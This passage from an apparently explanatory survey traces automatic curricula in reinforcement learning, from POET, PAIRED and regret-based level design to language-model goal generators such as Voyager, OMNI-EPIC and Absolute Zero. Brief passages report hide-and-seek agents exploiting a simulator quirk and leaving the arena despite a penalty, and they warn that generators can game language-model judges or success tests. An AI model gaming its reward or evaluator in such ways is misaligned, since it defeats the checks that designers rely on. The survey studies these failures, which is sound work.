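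*Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) addressed the first limit by replacing the short list of obstacle settings with a small neural network that draws the terrain and can add ever finer detail. It also changed how POET judges novelty. The original compared obstacle settings, so it could recognise only the kinds of novelty its designers had thought of. The new version tests all past and present agents on a course and ranks them. If an agent that walks with one leg raised comes last on flat ground but first on a course with high stumps, the course with stumps poses a new kind of challenge.

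The test of whether the system kept going was the number of new courses it had both created and solved. By this count, the original POET levelled off, while the enhanced version was still adding courses when the run ended. This is the period's best evidence of sustained escalation, and it came from enlarging the space of possible courses.

### Automatic domain randomisation: ranges that widen with success

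Robots that learn in a simulator often fail in the real world because the simulator gets some of the physics wrong. A common remedy is domain randomisation, which varies the simulated physics from one episode to the next so the robot learns to cope with many versions of the world. Engineers used to set the range of variation by hand, but in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) had an algorithm set it while training a robot hand at OpenAI.

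Automatic domain randomisation gives every physical property a lower and an upper limit. At first both limits equal the value measured on the real robot, so there is only one environment. The algorithm then repeatedly picks one limit of one property, sets the property to that value, draws all the other properties at random from their current ranges, and lets the agent practise. Once it has enough results for that limit, it moves the limit outward if the average number of successes reaches an upper threshold, and inward if the average is at or below a lower one.

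The trace below shows the upper limit on gravity, in metres per second squared. The numbers are invented, with an upper threshold of 20 successes, a lower threshold of 10 and steps of 0.2.

| Upper limit on gravity | Average successes at that limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| 9.8 | 31 | 10.0 |
| 10.0 | 24 | 10.2 |
| 10.2 | 14 | 10.2 |
| 10.2 | 22 | 10.4 |
| 10.4 | 8 | 10.2 |

By the end of the real training, gravity ranged from 6 to 14, and the weight of the cube from 36 to 158 grams.

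Akkaya and colleagues measured the breadth of the ranges by averaging the logarithms of their widths, so doubling every range adds 0.69. They first tested the method on a simpler task, turning a block to as many as 50 requested positions in a row. The table shows averages over ten trials on the real hand.

| Training | Breadth | Successes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-set ranges, about 14 days | −0.35 | 2.7 |
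| Automatic ranges, about 14 days | 0.13 | 13.3 |
| Automatic ranges, longer and at larger scale | 0.39 | 32.0 |

They also trained agents from scratch with the ranges fixed at four of the widths the algorithm had reached. All of these agents learned more slowly than one whose ranges widened gradually, and the wider the fixed ranges, the more slowly they learned.

The −0.35 in the first row comes from a side experiment in which Akkaya and colleagues ran the algorithm with the hand-trained agent's learning switched off, to find out how much variation that agent could handle. After a while the ranges stopped changing. So the algorithm, like the throwing robot's 10–90 rule, only tracks the limit of what the agent can do, and without further learning the difficulty eventually stops rising. While the agent keeps learning, nothing in the thresholds stops the ranges from widening.

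On the Rubik's cube, an ordinary program chose which faces to turn, and the hand had to carry out the moves. After the equivalent of about 13,000 years of practice, the best agent completed a full scramble of 43 moves in two out of ten trials, and half a scramble in six. Sensors inside the cube tracked the positions of the faces. Using only cameras, the agent completed two half scrambles and no full ones.

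### Hide-and-seek: competition with no generator at all

Opponents can make the world harder for each other without a generator. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put two small teams of simulated agents, hiders and seekers, in an arena with walls, movable boxes and ramps. Hiders earn 1 at each step if no seeker can see any of them, and −1 otherwise. Seekers earn the opposite. During the first 40% of each game, the seekers cannot move and nobody scores. Agents can grab objects and lock them in place, but they earn nothing for doing so.

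| Games played | What changed |
|---|---|
| Start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them |
| About 100 million | Seekers push ramps against the shelters and climb in |
| About 110 million | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them |
| About 380 million | Seekers take a box to a locked ramp, climb on top and ride the box to the shelter |
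| Later | Hiders lock every box before building |

Agents can ride boxes because a quirk in the simulator lets them move even when they aren't standing on the ground, so an agent that grips the box beneath it carries the box along. Baker and colleagues also saw hiders leave the arena behind a shield of boxes, despite a penalty of 10 for going too far out.

The reward never changed, and nobody measured difficulty. The hiders can even fully meet their goal within a single game, since a team that stays out of sight throughout can't do any better. But they had to keep changing how they met it because the seekers kept learning. An agent's task can therefore keep getting harder even when neither its goal nor any rule for choosing goals requires it.

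Baker and colleagues had expected the locked ramps to be the last stage, so the two later strategies surprised them. They describe the range of strategies in this arena as inherently bounded and think the agents are unlikely to get past the sixth. When they varied the arena less between games, fewer stages appeared. They also tested agents on five other tasks, such as locking boxes in a hidden order. Agents that had played hide-and-seek learned slightly faster and finished slightly better on three of them.

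### Regret

POET's thresholds apply only to one walker, and competition needs an opponent. A more general way to find useful levels is to measure *regret*, the gap between the best score achievable on a level and the score the agent gets there. If *V*<sub>θ</sub>(π) is the expected score of policy π on level θ, and π\* is the best policy for that level, then

regret<sub>θ</sub>(π) = *V*<sub>θ</sub>(π\*) − *V*<sub>θ</sub>(π).

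Suppose an agent earns 1 for reaching the exit of a maze, minus 0.01 for each step, and 0 if it never gets out. The table gives invented scores for four mazes, early in training and after the agent has learned to get around a wall.

| Maze | Best score | Early score | Early regret | Later score | Later regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room, exit 10 steps away | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0 |
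| One wall, exit 25 steps away | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.03 |
| Winding path of 60 steps | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Exit walled in | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Walling in the exit would work for a generator that only tries to make the agent fail, but it creates no regret, because even a perfect agent would fail. A generator that maximises regret chooses the maze with one wall first, and the winding path once the agent has learned to get round the wall.

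The time penalty gives the easier maze the higher regret. Without it, every solvable maze that the agent always fails would have a regret of 1, and the generator would not favor a 25-step maze over a 60-step one.

Regret also handles goals that are hard only by chance, such as long throws in gusty wind, because it is zero once the agent does as well as any policy could. But calculating regret, like calculating the score in *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, requires knowing how well the best policy would do.

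### PAIRED: measuring regret with a second agent

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, estimated the best score by training a second agent. Their algorithm, PAIRED, has three neural networks. The *protagonist* is the agent that the designers want to train, the *antagonist* is its rival, and the *adversary* builds the levels. In the maze experiments, the adversary places the agent, then the exit, then the walls one at a time. PAIRED repeats four steps:

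1. The adversary builds a level.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt it several times.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score.
4. It adjusts the adversary and the antagonist to increase this number, and the protagonist to reduce it.

In asymmetric self-play, Alice shows that a task is possible by doing it herself. The antagonist plays a similar role for whole levels. If neither agent can solve a level, the estimate is zero, so the adversary gains nothing from impossible levels or from solvable ones that are beyond both agents. This keeps the difficulty close to what the better agent can already do.

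Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with random mazes and with an adversary trained only to make the agent fail. During training, the mazes that PAIRED's protagonist could solve grew steadily longer, while those the other agents could solve stayed about the same length. The researchers then tested all the agents on mazes that people had designed. On a labyrinth, PAIRED's agent succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for the agent trained with the purely hostile adversary and 0% for the one trained on random mazes. On another maze, PAIRED's agent succeeded in 18% of trials and the other two in 0%. PAIRED's agent still failed most trials on both mazes.

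Luck can distort the estimate, because it compares one agent's best attempt with the other's average. Suppose two perfect agents each make four attempts at a level where even perfect play succeeds only half the time. The antagonist has about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once, while the protagonist's average success rate is 50%. The estimated regret is then about 0.44 on average, although the true regret is zero.

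### What happens at equilibrium

Dennis and colleagues also proved what PAIRED would produce if it settled down. A *Nash equilibrium* is a situation in which no player can do better by changing its behaviour alone. The antagonist and the adversary want the same thing, so the proof treats them as one player. Whatever that player gains, the protagonist loses, which makes the game zero-sum and allows the use of a standard theorem about such games. It follows that the protagonist plays a *minimax-regret* policy, the one whose largest regret over all levels is as small as possible:

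π ∈ argmin<sub>π</sub> max<sub>θ</sub> regret<sub>θ</sub>(π).

The smallest possible worst-case regret can be above zero. Suppose the exit is at one end of a corridor, 10 steps from the agent, and the agent can't see which end. If it knew, it could always score 0.90. An agent that always tries the left end first scores 0.90 when the exit is there, but when the exit is on the right it takes 30 steps and scores 0.70, a regret of 0.20. An agent that tosses a coin to choose which end to try first averages 0.80 wherever the exit is, a regret of 0.10, and no policy has a smaller worst case.

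A second theorem concerns tasks with a clear difference between success and failure. If some policy succeeds on every level where success is possible, then a minimax-regret policy does too, provided that the success scores and the failure scores each span less than the gap between the worst success and the best failure. The mazes in the table break this condition because their success scores range from 0.40 to 0.90, a spread of 0.50, while the gap between the worst success and failure is only 0.40. Halving the time penalty would make the successes range from 0.70 to 0.95 and satisfy the condition.

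Target escalation stops at equilibrium. Once the agent's worst-case regret is as low as it can be, no level would give the adversary more reward, so it has no incentive to make levels harder. A generator rewarded for regret can therefore be satisfied in principle, unlike one rewarded for difficulty itself. This holds only for a fixed set of levels. If an engineer let the adversary place doors as well as walls, new levels with high regret would appear and escalation would resume. The proof also assumes that the players reach an equilibrium, and Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that systems of several learning agents may never do so.

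### Replaying and editing levels

Training an adversary turned out to be difficult, because it places dozens of walls before it learns whether the result was any good. In *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020), Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel did without one. Their algorithm draws levels at random, gives each a score for how much the agent could still learn from it, and often returns to the best ones. It chooses an old level with probability

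*P* = (1 − ρ) × *P*<sub>S</sub> + ρ × *P*<sub>C</sub>,

where *P*<sub>S</sub> favours levels with high scores, *P*<sub>C</sub> favours levels the agent has not visited for a long time, and ρ sets the balance. Suppose ρ is 0.1 and the agent mastered a level long ago. Its share of *P*<sub>S</sub> is 0 and its share of *P*<sub>C</sub> is 70%, so the agent returns to it 7% of the time. This keeps its score up to date in case the agent has forgotten how to solve it, which is also what SAGG-RIAC's random goals are for.

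*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) made a small change that gave the method PAIRED's guarantee that the agent plays a minimax-regret policy at equilibrium. The agent still tries new random levels, but the algorithm uses those attempts only to score the levels, and the agent learns only from levels that it replays. The agent also learns more effectively this way, even though it learns from only part of its experience.

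Random search rarely finds a good level when the number of possible levels is large, and the search gets harder as the agent improves. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) therefore combined replay with POET's idea of changing existing levels. After the agent practises on a level, the paper's algorithm, ACCEL, makes a few random edits to it, such as adding or removing a wall. It then tests the agent on the edited level and keeps that level only if its estimated regret is high. The mazes started as empty rooms but quickly filled with walls and needed longer and longer routes.

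ACCEL assumes that a small edit changes regret only a little. A single wall that seals off the exit is an exception, but the agent then fails the edited maze, so the maze gets a low score and ACCEL leaves it out.

Parker-Holder and colleagues report that ACCEL's typical success rate on a set of human-designed mazes was close to perfect, while replay without editing stayed below 80%. On the two-legged walker, ACCEL reached courses about as complex as POET's with less than 0.05% of the practice and a single graphics card. ACCEL trains one agent for all courses, while POET trains a separate agent for each.

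### XLand and AdA

DeepMind applied these ideas on a much larger scale in XLand, a simulated 3D world of ramps, platforms and movable objects. A task combines a landscape, a game such as keeping one object near another, and sometimes other players. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes a system that proposes tasks at random and passes a task on to the agent only if it meets three conditions, which the system checks by playing a few trial games:

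- the agent seldom gets a high score on the task;
- the agent usually does better than a simple control policy;
- the control policy seldom gets a high score.

For the throwing robot, the first condition rules out a target at 3 metres, which it nearly always hits. The second rules out a target at 40 metres, where it does no better than a robot that moves its arm at random. The third rules out a target so wide that random throws hit it.

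Training ran over several generations, with each new group of agents starting by imitating the best agent of the previous one. Each agent in the last generation took about 200 billion steps on 3.4 million different tasks. The agents failed completely on only a small percentage of the test tasks, none of which were part of training, and people couldn't do those few tasks either.

The researchers measured progress relative to the best score their agents could achieve on each task, so the standard rose when a better agent appeared. As with Ranked Reward, agents can therefore improve while their relative scores stay steady.

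*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) gave its agent, AdA, a harder problem. AdA had to work out the rules of an unfamiliar task by experimenting, within a few attempts. Its network's weights stayed fixed, so it could rely only on its memory of earlier attempts. Akkaya and colleagues had seen a simpler form of this adaptation in their robot hand, which flipped the cube faster as it got used to the cube's physics during a trial.

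DeepMind trained AdA on a pool of billions of tasks and compared two ways of choosing among them, including a version of prioritised level replay. Both did better than choosing at random. On 30 handwritten test tasks, AdA and human players improved at about the same pace as they made more attempts. AdA improved on more than 80% of the tasks, but on a few it did not adapt as people did.

### Two problems with regret

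Nobody can calculate the best possible score in a complicated world, so replay methods use estimates based on the agent's own record. One common estimate, maximum Monte Carlo, is the highest score the agent has ever had on a level minus the score it now predicts. Another, positive value loss, compares the agent's predictions with the results at each step and averages only the amounts by which the results were better. The table shows the maximum Monte Carlo estimate for a level scored 1 for success and 0 for failure, when the agent's predictions are accurate.

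| Level | Agent's success rate | Best possible | True regret | Maximum Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Half learned | 50% | 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Solvable, never yet solved | 0% | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| Decided by a coin flip | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.5 |

The estimate is right in the first two rows and wrong in the last two. If the agent has never solved a level, its record contains no evidence that the level can be solved.

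In *No Regrets* (2024), Rutherford and colleagues found that both common estimates of regret follow the agent's success rate more closely than its actual regret. As a result, the agents spent much of their time on levels they had already mastered. A likely reason is that an agent's expectations are never quite accurate, so it keeps doing slightly better than expected on levels it can solve, but never on levels it always fails.

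Rutherford and colleagues replaced the estimates with *p*(1 − *p*), the learnability score that Foster and colleagues later used for mathematics questions, and outperformed the regret-based methods in several environments. Unlike true regret, this score favours levels decided by chance and ignores levels the agent always fails, even those it could learn with help. The results suggest that in these environments, avoiding mastered levels mattered more than these flaws.

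The other problem is that a generator that maximises regret can get stuck on levels where the agent can't improve, even if its estimate of regret is perfect. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) pointed this out in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*. In the corridor with the hidden exit, the agent's regret is 0.10 however much it practises. Suppose that in another maze the agent takes eight unnecessary steps, for a regret of 0.08, and could learn to avoid them. The generator always chooses the corridor, so the agent never practises the maze where it could improve.

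Beukman and colleagues showed in experiments that learning does stall early for this reason. Their algorithm, ReMiDi, keeps the worst-case guarantee and continues to improve the agent on the remaining levels. So an agent at the end point of the minimax-regret game may still have more to learn, even though the generator can no longer find levels with higher regret.

### Do the generators keep going?

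Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly treats levelling off as a fault to repair, and it looks for the fault in different places.

Some researchers study how the generator chooses levels. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, report that existing estimates of regret miss the challenging levels, a problem that worsens as the environment grows. They propose a different estimate and a generator that gets feedback more often while it builds a level. Together these consistently beat earlier methods, by a wider margin in larger environments. *TRACED* (2025) adds the agent's error in predicting what will happen next to the regret estimate, and accounts for how practice on one level affects others. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026), in which a language model writes the environments, chooses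 levels by learnability instead, citing Rutherford and colleagues' findings.

Other methods expand what the generator can vary, as *Enhanced POET* did. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) has the generator choose the task and the level together. The generator can then raise the difficulty in more ways, but it can also produce more pairings that no agent could solve.

In *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) ran several kinds of generator for much longer than usual, and the agents stopped improving or got worse. They identified unstable learning as a cause, separate from the choice of levels. As performance stalled or fell, the weights in the agents' networks grew, the networks' internal representations became less varied, and the agents' estimates of how well they were doing became less accurate. Researchers had already seen similar problems in ordinary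 deep reinforcement learning. Stabilising the agents' learning improved performance over long runs and on unfamiliar levels, with the same generator and the same amount of practice.

An adaptive generator makes it hard to tell when an agent's network has lost its ability to learn, because the generator chooses new levels according to what the agent can do now. After such a loss, the levels stop getting harder, just as they would if the agent had reached the limit of the environment.

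## 2023 to 2025: language models that invent goals

Goals in ordinary language give a generator far more choice than *Enhanced POET*'s terrain did. Unlike a square on AMIGo's grid or an outcome from MEGA's record, a sentence can describe something that no engineer listed and the agent has never done. Teodorescu and colleagues point out that sentences can also leave out what doesn't matter. The instruction "go to the garden" omits the colour of the sky, which a photograph of the garden would include in the goal even though the agent can't change it.

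Goals written in language are harder to score than numerical targets. A line of code can check whether a throw reached 5 metres, but there is no ready-made check for "tidy up the kitchen". It is also easy to write pointless or impossible goals. A system that invents goals in language therefore needs a way to judge whether it has succeeded and which goals are worth setting. From 2023, researchers began using large language models for both.

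### IMAGINE: new goals from old words

*Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier agent, IMAGINE, that doesn't use a large language model. The agent is a simulated hand in a two-dimensional world of plants, animals and furniture. It can go somewhere, grasp a thing, or make an animal or plant grow by bringing it supplies. It starts with no goals. After each episode, a scripted "social partner" describes what the agent did in short sentences such as "grasp red lion", and each sentence becomes a goal. The agent also uses these descriptions to train a network that predicts whether a sentence is true of a scene, and this network provides the reward.

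The algorithm invents goals by swapping words. If the agent has learned "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", which differ by one word, the algorithm treats "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable. From "grasp green tree" it then makes "grow green tree", which the partner has never mentioned. The same rule also produces impossible goals such as "grow red lamp", and only about 45% of the imagined goals were achievable.

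On test goals that the partner never described, agents that imagined goals succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 51% for agents that didn't. For example, the partner had described growing animals, which eat and drink, but never growing plants, which need water. At first the agent brought plants food and water equally often. Once it set itself goals of growing plants, its reward network rewarded it only for bringing water, and it learned to bring water more often. The gain from imagining goals depended on a network that processed each object separately. With an ordinary network, success stayed near 15% either way.

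IMAGINE picks half the time from the goals it knows and half the time from those it has imagined. It does not rank them by difficulty or value, so its goals become more varied but not necessarily harder. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021) notes that IMAGINE's sentences follow simple patterns, which limits what it can imagine.

### Voyager: a curriculum in a prompt

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, gave the job of setting goals to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Their agent plays Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft better and better tools, with no fixed end. The model's weights never change during play, and the agent improves by building up a library of small programs:

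1. GPT-4 receives the agent's inventory and surroundings, the tasks it has completed and failed, and an instruction to "discover as many diverse things as possible" without picking anything too hard yet. It replies with the next task, such as making a stone shovel.
2. GPT-4 writes a program for the task, with the five most relevant programs from the library to build on.
3. The program runs in the game, and any errors or messages about missing materials go back to GPT-4.
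4. A second GPT-4 reads the agent's state and decides whether it has completed the task. If not, it suggests what to change.
5. If the task is complete, the program joins the library. If the agent is still stuck after four rounds, it asks for another task.

The prompt works roughly like the 10–90 rule, but without measuring success rates. One instruction directs the model toward new things, and another limits the difficulty. Although each task can be completed, no number of discoveries would be enough to satisfy the instruction behind them.

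The table gives the average number of prompting rounds needed to make the first tool of each material, counting only the successful runs out of three. AutoGPT is a program in which a language model breaks a large goal into smaller ones.

| Tool | Voyager | Voyager without its library | AutoGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden | 6 | 7 | 92 |
| Stone | 11 | 9 | 94 |
| Iron | 21 | 29 | 135 |
| Diamond | 102 (one run) | Never | Never |

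Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds, 3.3 times as many as earlier methods. Wang and colleagues had to adapt those methods to Minecraft themselves, so that comparison is less informative than the tests in which they removed or replaced parts of Voyager. Replacing GPT-4's curriculum with a random one cut the number of items by 93%, and removing the GPT-4 that judges success cut it by 73%. A hand-designed curriculum also did worse than GPT-4's.

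GPT-4 sometimes set impossible goals, such as crafting a copper sword, which did not exist in the game. The success check also sometimes failed to recognise spider string as evidence that the agent had beaten a spider.

### OMNI: learnable and interesting

An agent that chooses goals by learning progress can stay busy with trivial variations. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that endlessly rearranges silverware into slightly new patterns, getting better each time. Researchers had tried to define "interesting" with formulas for novelty or diversity, but agents had found ways to score well without doing anything interesting. Zhang and colleagues asked a language model instead, because people write a great deal about what they find interesting or boring.

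In the first version of OMNI, the tasks come from a fixed list. The algorithm computes a weight for each task from its learning progress and multiplies it by 0.001 if the language model labels the task boring. Suppose an agent can already collect one piece of wood and is choosing between "collect 2 wood", with a weight of 0.30, and "make a stone pickaxe", with a weight of 0.10. Based on learning progress alone, it would spend 75% of its practice on the wood. If the model labels that task boring, it would spend 99.7% on the pickaxe.

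The main test used Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. Zhang and colleagues mixed 15 tasks they considered interesting with 90 repetitive ones (such as collecting more of the same thing) and 1,023 that the agent always failed. In the table, a task counts as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time, and each figure is the median of ten runs.

| How the algorithm chose tasks | Interesting tasks learned, of 15 | Interesting and boring tasks learned, of 105 |
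|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 |
| By learning progress | 9 | 55 |
| By learning progress and GPT-3's judgement | 14 | 82 |

GPT-3's judgement did almost as well as an ideal judge that applied the researchers' own labels. However, the boring tasks in this test were mostly repeats of the interesting ones, and in two other tests they were combinations of interesting tasks or the same task in different words. The results show that a language model can spot near-duplicates, which is easier than knowing which skills are worth having.

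In a second version, GPT-4 invented tasks for a robot in a simulated kitchen and wrote code to check them. For "slice the potato with the knife", the code checked, in order, that the robot saw the potato, that it saw the knife, and that the potato was in slices. The code did not check whether the robot was holding the knife, so whether the robot had to use it depended on the simulator.

The robot learned 13 tasks, compared with 2 when randomly generated tasks were selected by learning progress. Most of the random tasks were too hard, and the prompt for GPT-4 specified tasks that were learnable as well as interesting. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the gain came from GPT-4's judgment of what is interesting.

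Zhang and colleagues expect any such judge to fail once a system optimises against it. A goal generator trained to maximise the model's ratings would eventually find tasks that the model rated highly and people did not. They suggest correcting the model regularly with human feedback.

### OMNI-EPIC: writing the world as code

OMNI could only set tasks in worlds that somebody had already built. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, had language models write the worlds too. The system keeps an archive of tasks that its agents have learned or failed, and adds to it as follows:

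1. It picks a past task at random and retrieves similar ones. A language model reads them and proposes a new task.
2. A language model writes Python code for the world, the reward and a separate test of success. It gets up to five chances to fix errors.
3. A language model compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive, and discards it if it adds nothing interesting.
4. An agent trains on the task, starting from the policy that solved the most similar earlier one.
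5. If the agent succeeds, the task joins the archive. If not, the language model changes the world or the reward and the agent tries again. After a set number of attempts, the task joins the archive as a failure.

In one run, simulated R2D2 robots learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the system discarded one task as uninteresting. After robots had crossed a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, the next bridge had both. When a robot failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, later platform tasks left out the box. After another failed on an obstacle course, the system wrote one with fewer obstacles. The system lowered the difficulty as well as raising it, and no engineer had to set thresholds like POET's.

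Faldor and colleagues measured progress with *Enhanced POET*'s count of tasks created and solved, but a language model also had to judge each task interesting. The count was still rising when the runs ended, and it rose faster than in a version without the interestingness judgements, although requiring a model's approval favours a generator designed to meet that requirement. OMNI-EPIC also produced a wider variety of tasks, on a measure that does not use this judgement. That test used longer runs that skipped training and assumed the robots would succeed at everything, so it doesn't show what they could learn.

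The agent trains on the reward but not on the success test, which makes it less likely to learn tricks that fool the test. But a language model writes the test, and in a study with 50 participants, people agreed with the test's results 72.7% of the time. If the test wrongly passes an agent, a skill that no agent has enters the archive, and later tasks may build on it.

### LMA3: one model in three roles

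In Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, ChatGPT has even more control. Their agent, LMA3, acts by text commands in a simulated kitchen, with 25 steps per episode. Nobody gives it a list of goals or a reward. ChatGPT has three jobs:

- It reads a record of the episode and lists up to ten goals that the agent achieved, whether or not the agent was aiming for them. This is a verbal form of hindsight replay.
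- It proposes a new goal made of two to four goals that the agent has already achieved.
- It reads the record again and decides which goals earn a reward.

For the first 4,000 episodes, the agent practises goals chosen at random from ChatGPT's descriptions. After that, ChatGPT combines them into longer goals, which can become parts of still longer ones. Each episode ends after 25 steps, and without that limit the combinations could grow indefinitely.

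ChatGPT can reward goals that a programmer would struggle to write a test for, such as hiding an object. The 11 example descriptions in its prompt affect what it counts as an achievement. To steer the agent toward more abstract and creative goals, the researchers in one version replaced plain examples, like roasting a white onion, with more elaborate ones, like finding out whether there is anything on the keyholder.

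Colas and colleagues report that the agents mastered a large variety of skills. The kitchen was identical in every episode, and they used a crude learning algorithm to limit the cost of calls to ChatGPT, so their results are evidence about inventing goals rather than about general skill. The design does not check ChatGPT's judgement against the state of the kitchen. If ChatGPT misjudges a certain kind of episode, the agent will practise the mistake.

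### Goals as reward code

Pourcel, Carta and colleagues (2024), in *Autotelic LLM-Based Exploration for Goal-Conditioned RL*, had a language model write each goal as reward function code, based on estimates of how learnable and how difficult the goal would be. Running the code shows whether the agent has achieved the goal. The system trains one agent on all its goals and chooses among them by learning progress, whereas OMNI-EPIC trains a specialist for each task. In preliminary experiments, more of the new system's goals were learnable than with an adapted version of OMNI-EPIC. This is thin evidence that a language model's judgment of which goals are worthwhile is a poor substitute for information about what the agent can learn.

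### MAGELLAN: predicting progress on 25,000 goals

Measuring learning progress becomes expensive when there are many goals. Testing an agent once on each of 25,000 goals after every 1,000 practice episodes would take 25 test episodes for each practice episode. Engineers can sort the goals into groups, as in CURIOUS, but somebody has to know the right groups in advance. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, trained a language model to predict the agent's chance of success on any goal from its wording. The estimate of learning progress on goal *g* is

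| *C*<sub>now</sub>(*g*) − *C*<sub>before</sub>(*g*) |,

where *C*<sub>now</sub> is the current prediction and *C*<sub>before</sub> is the prediction from an older copy of the model's weights.

Suppose the agent has been learning to grow rabbits. The current model might predict a success rate of 0.60 for "grow deer", where the older copy predicts 0.35. The estimated progress is 0.25, even if the agent has never tried to grow a deer. The agent picks goals with probability proportional to their estimated progress, except for a share of random picks that falls from 100% to 20% during training.

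The test environment was a text game in which water grows plants, plants feed herbivores, and herbivores feed carnivores. Of the 25,000 goals, 80% were impossible because the scene lacked something the agent needed, and only 0.1% involved growing a carnivore. Among the methods that did not use expert-made groups of goals, only MAGELLAN reached 90% success in every category after 500,000 episodes. On goals the agent had never practised, its predictions were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for a method that tracked each goal separately and assumed zero for new ones.

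A method that used expert-made groups of goals learned faster than MAGELLAN. It put all the impossible goals into one of five groups, so only about a fifth of its random picks were impossible goals, compared with about four fifths of MAGELLAN's. MAGELLAN also chooses goals from a list rather than inventing them. Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising their results to real-world settings because they used a small model in a controlled environment.

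### An agent free to choose its own tasks

*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025) describes an agent that works on a computer instead of in a game. The researchers started from ReAct, a common design in which a language model plans, runs some code, reads the result and repeats. They added a step in which the agent writes down its own task before starting. If the user has given it a task, the agent may refine or replace it. The agent used Qwen3-4B, a small model, and could read, write and list files, including one that served as memory between runs.

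When it had no user, the agent chose to write a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime-number checker, a temperature converter, a palindrome checker, and several programs that test for perfect and square numbers. It solved these tasks very well, but they are common programming exercises, and Nachkov and colleagues attribute the choice to the model's training data. The tasks are also about equally easy, and nothing in the design measured difficulty or gave the agent a reason to raise it.

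The agent sometimes set itself the same task again because it had not recorded finishing it. Its tasks were most varied when it stored each task together with its actions and the outcome. When prompted to explore, it often got stuck reading the same files over and over.

When a user asked for more novel tasks, the agent adjusted its next choice sensibly, but it did not save the feedback to its memory file, so the effect soon disappeared. The agent also gave up early on vague requests, and it could answer questions about the program in its folder without recognising that it was that program. These are qualitative observations of one small model, with no success rates, so they don't show how a larger model would behave.

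### Who judges, and what still limits the goals

| System | Who or what judges that the agent achieved a goal | Who or what judges that the goal was worth setting |
|---|---|---|
| IMAGINE | A network trained on the partner's descriptions | Nobody, apart from the choice of what the partner describes |
| Voyager | A second GPT-4 | GPT-4, following its prompt |
| OMNI | The game, or code that GPT-4 wrote | Learning progress and a language model |
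| OMNI-EPIC | Code that a language model wrote | A language model, both before and after writing the task |
| LMA3 | ChatGPT | ChatGPT |
| Pourcel and colleagues' system | Reward code that a language model wrote | Estimates of learnability and difficulty, then learning progress |
| MAGELLAN | The simulator | Predicted learning progress |
| Nachkov and colleagues' agent | The agent, with no separate check | The agent, with occasional user feedback |

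A language model can describe almost any goal, but the agent can only pursue those that its environment allows. OMNI-EPIC's worlds all run in one physics simulator. Faldor and colleagues suggest letting the language model modify simulators or write new ones, which would remove this external limit on the agent's goals.

Voyager is also limited by its programming interface. It acts through ready-made functions for tasks like mining and crafting, and it has no visual input. It built a house only when people looked at the result and told it what to fix, or broke the job into steps.

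In practice, the runs ended because of limits on money and computing time. GPT-4 cost 15 times as much as its predecessor, and OMNI-EPIC's runs with real training were short because the researchers could not afford longer ones. Neither system has a rule for deciding that it has done enough, so a larger budget would let it continue.

The hardest limit to measure is the models' judgement of what is interesting, which they learn from human text. This judgement kept OMNI from wasting practice on repeats, but it also led Nachkov and colleagues' agent to textbook exercises. Faldor and colleagues searched online for OMNI-EPIC's environments and did not find the same ones. They think a growing archive of discoveries could take the model's judgement well beyond what people have written about, but they leave this for future research.

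## From 2025: language models trained on problems they set themselves

Voyager and OMNI-EPIC never updated the weights of the language models that chose their goals. In 2025, several research groups began training language models on problems the models wrote themselves. To decide which problems were worth writing, the groups went back to measuring how often the solver succeeds.

The usual way to train a language model to reason is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, a program checks the answer, and the model earns a reward if the answer is correct. This requires many questions with known answers, which people have to write or collect. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) doubt that people can keep supplying enough of them, and suggest that a system may learn little from human questions once it surpasses people.

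### How Absolute Zero makes a problem

In their system, one language model is both the goal generator, which they call the proposer, and the solver. Every problem concerns a short Python program, an input and the output that the program returns. Suppose the program adds up the odd numbers in a list, the input is [3, 4, 5] and the output is 8. Hiding one of the three parts makes a problem:

- **Deduction.** The solver sees the program and the input, and predicts the output.
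- **Abduction.** The solver sees the program and the output, and finds an input that fits. Here [1, 7] is as good an answer as [3, 4, 5].
- **Induction.** The solver sees some inputs with their outputs and a short description, and writes the program. The check includes inputs that the solver hasn't seen.

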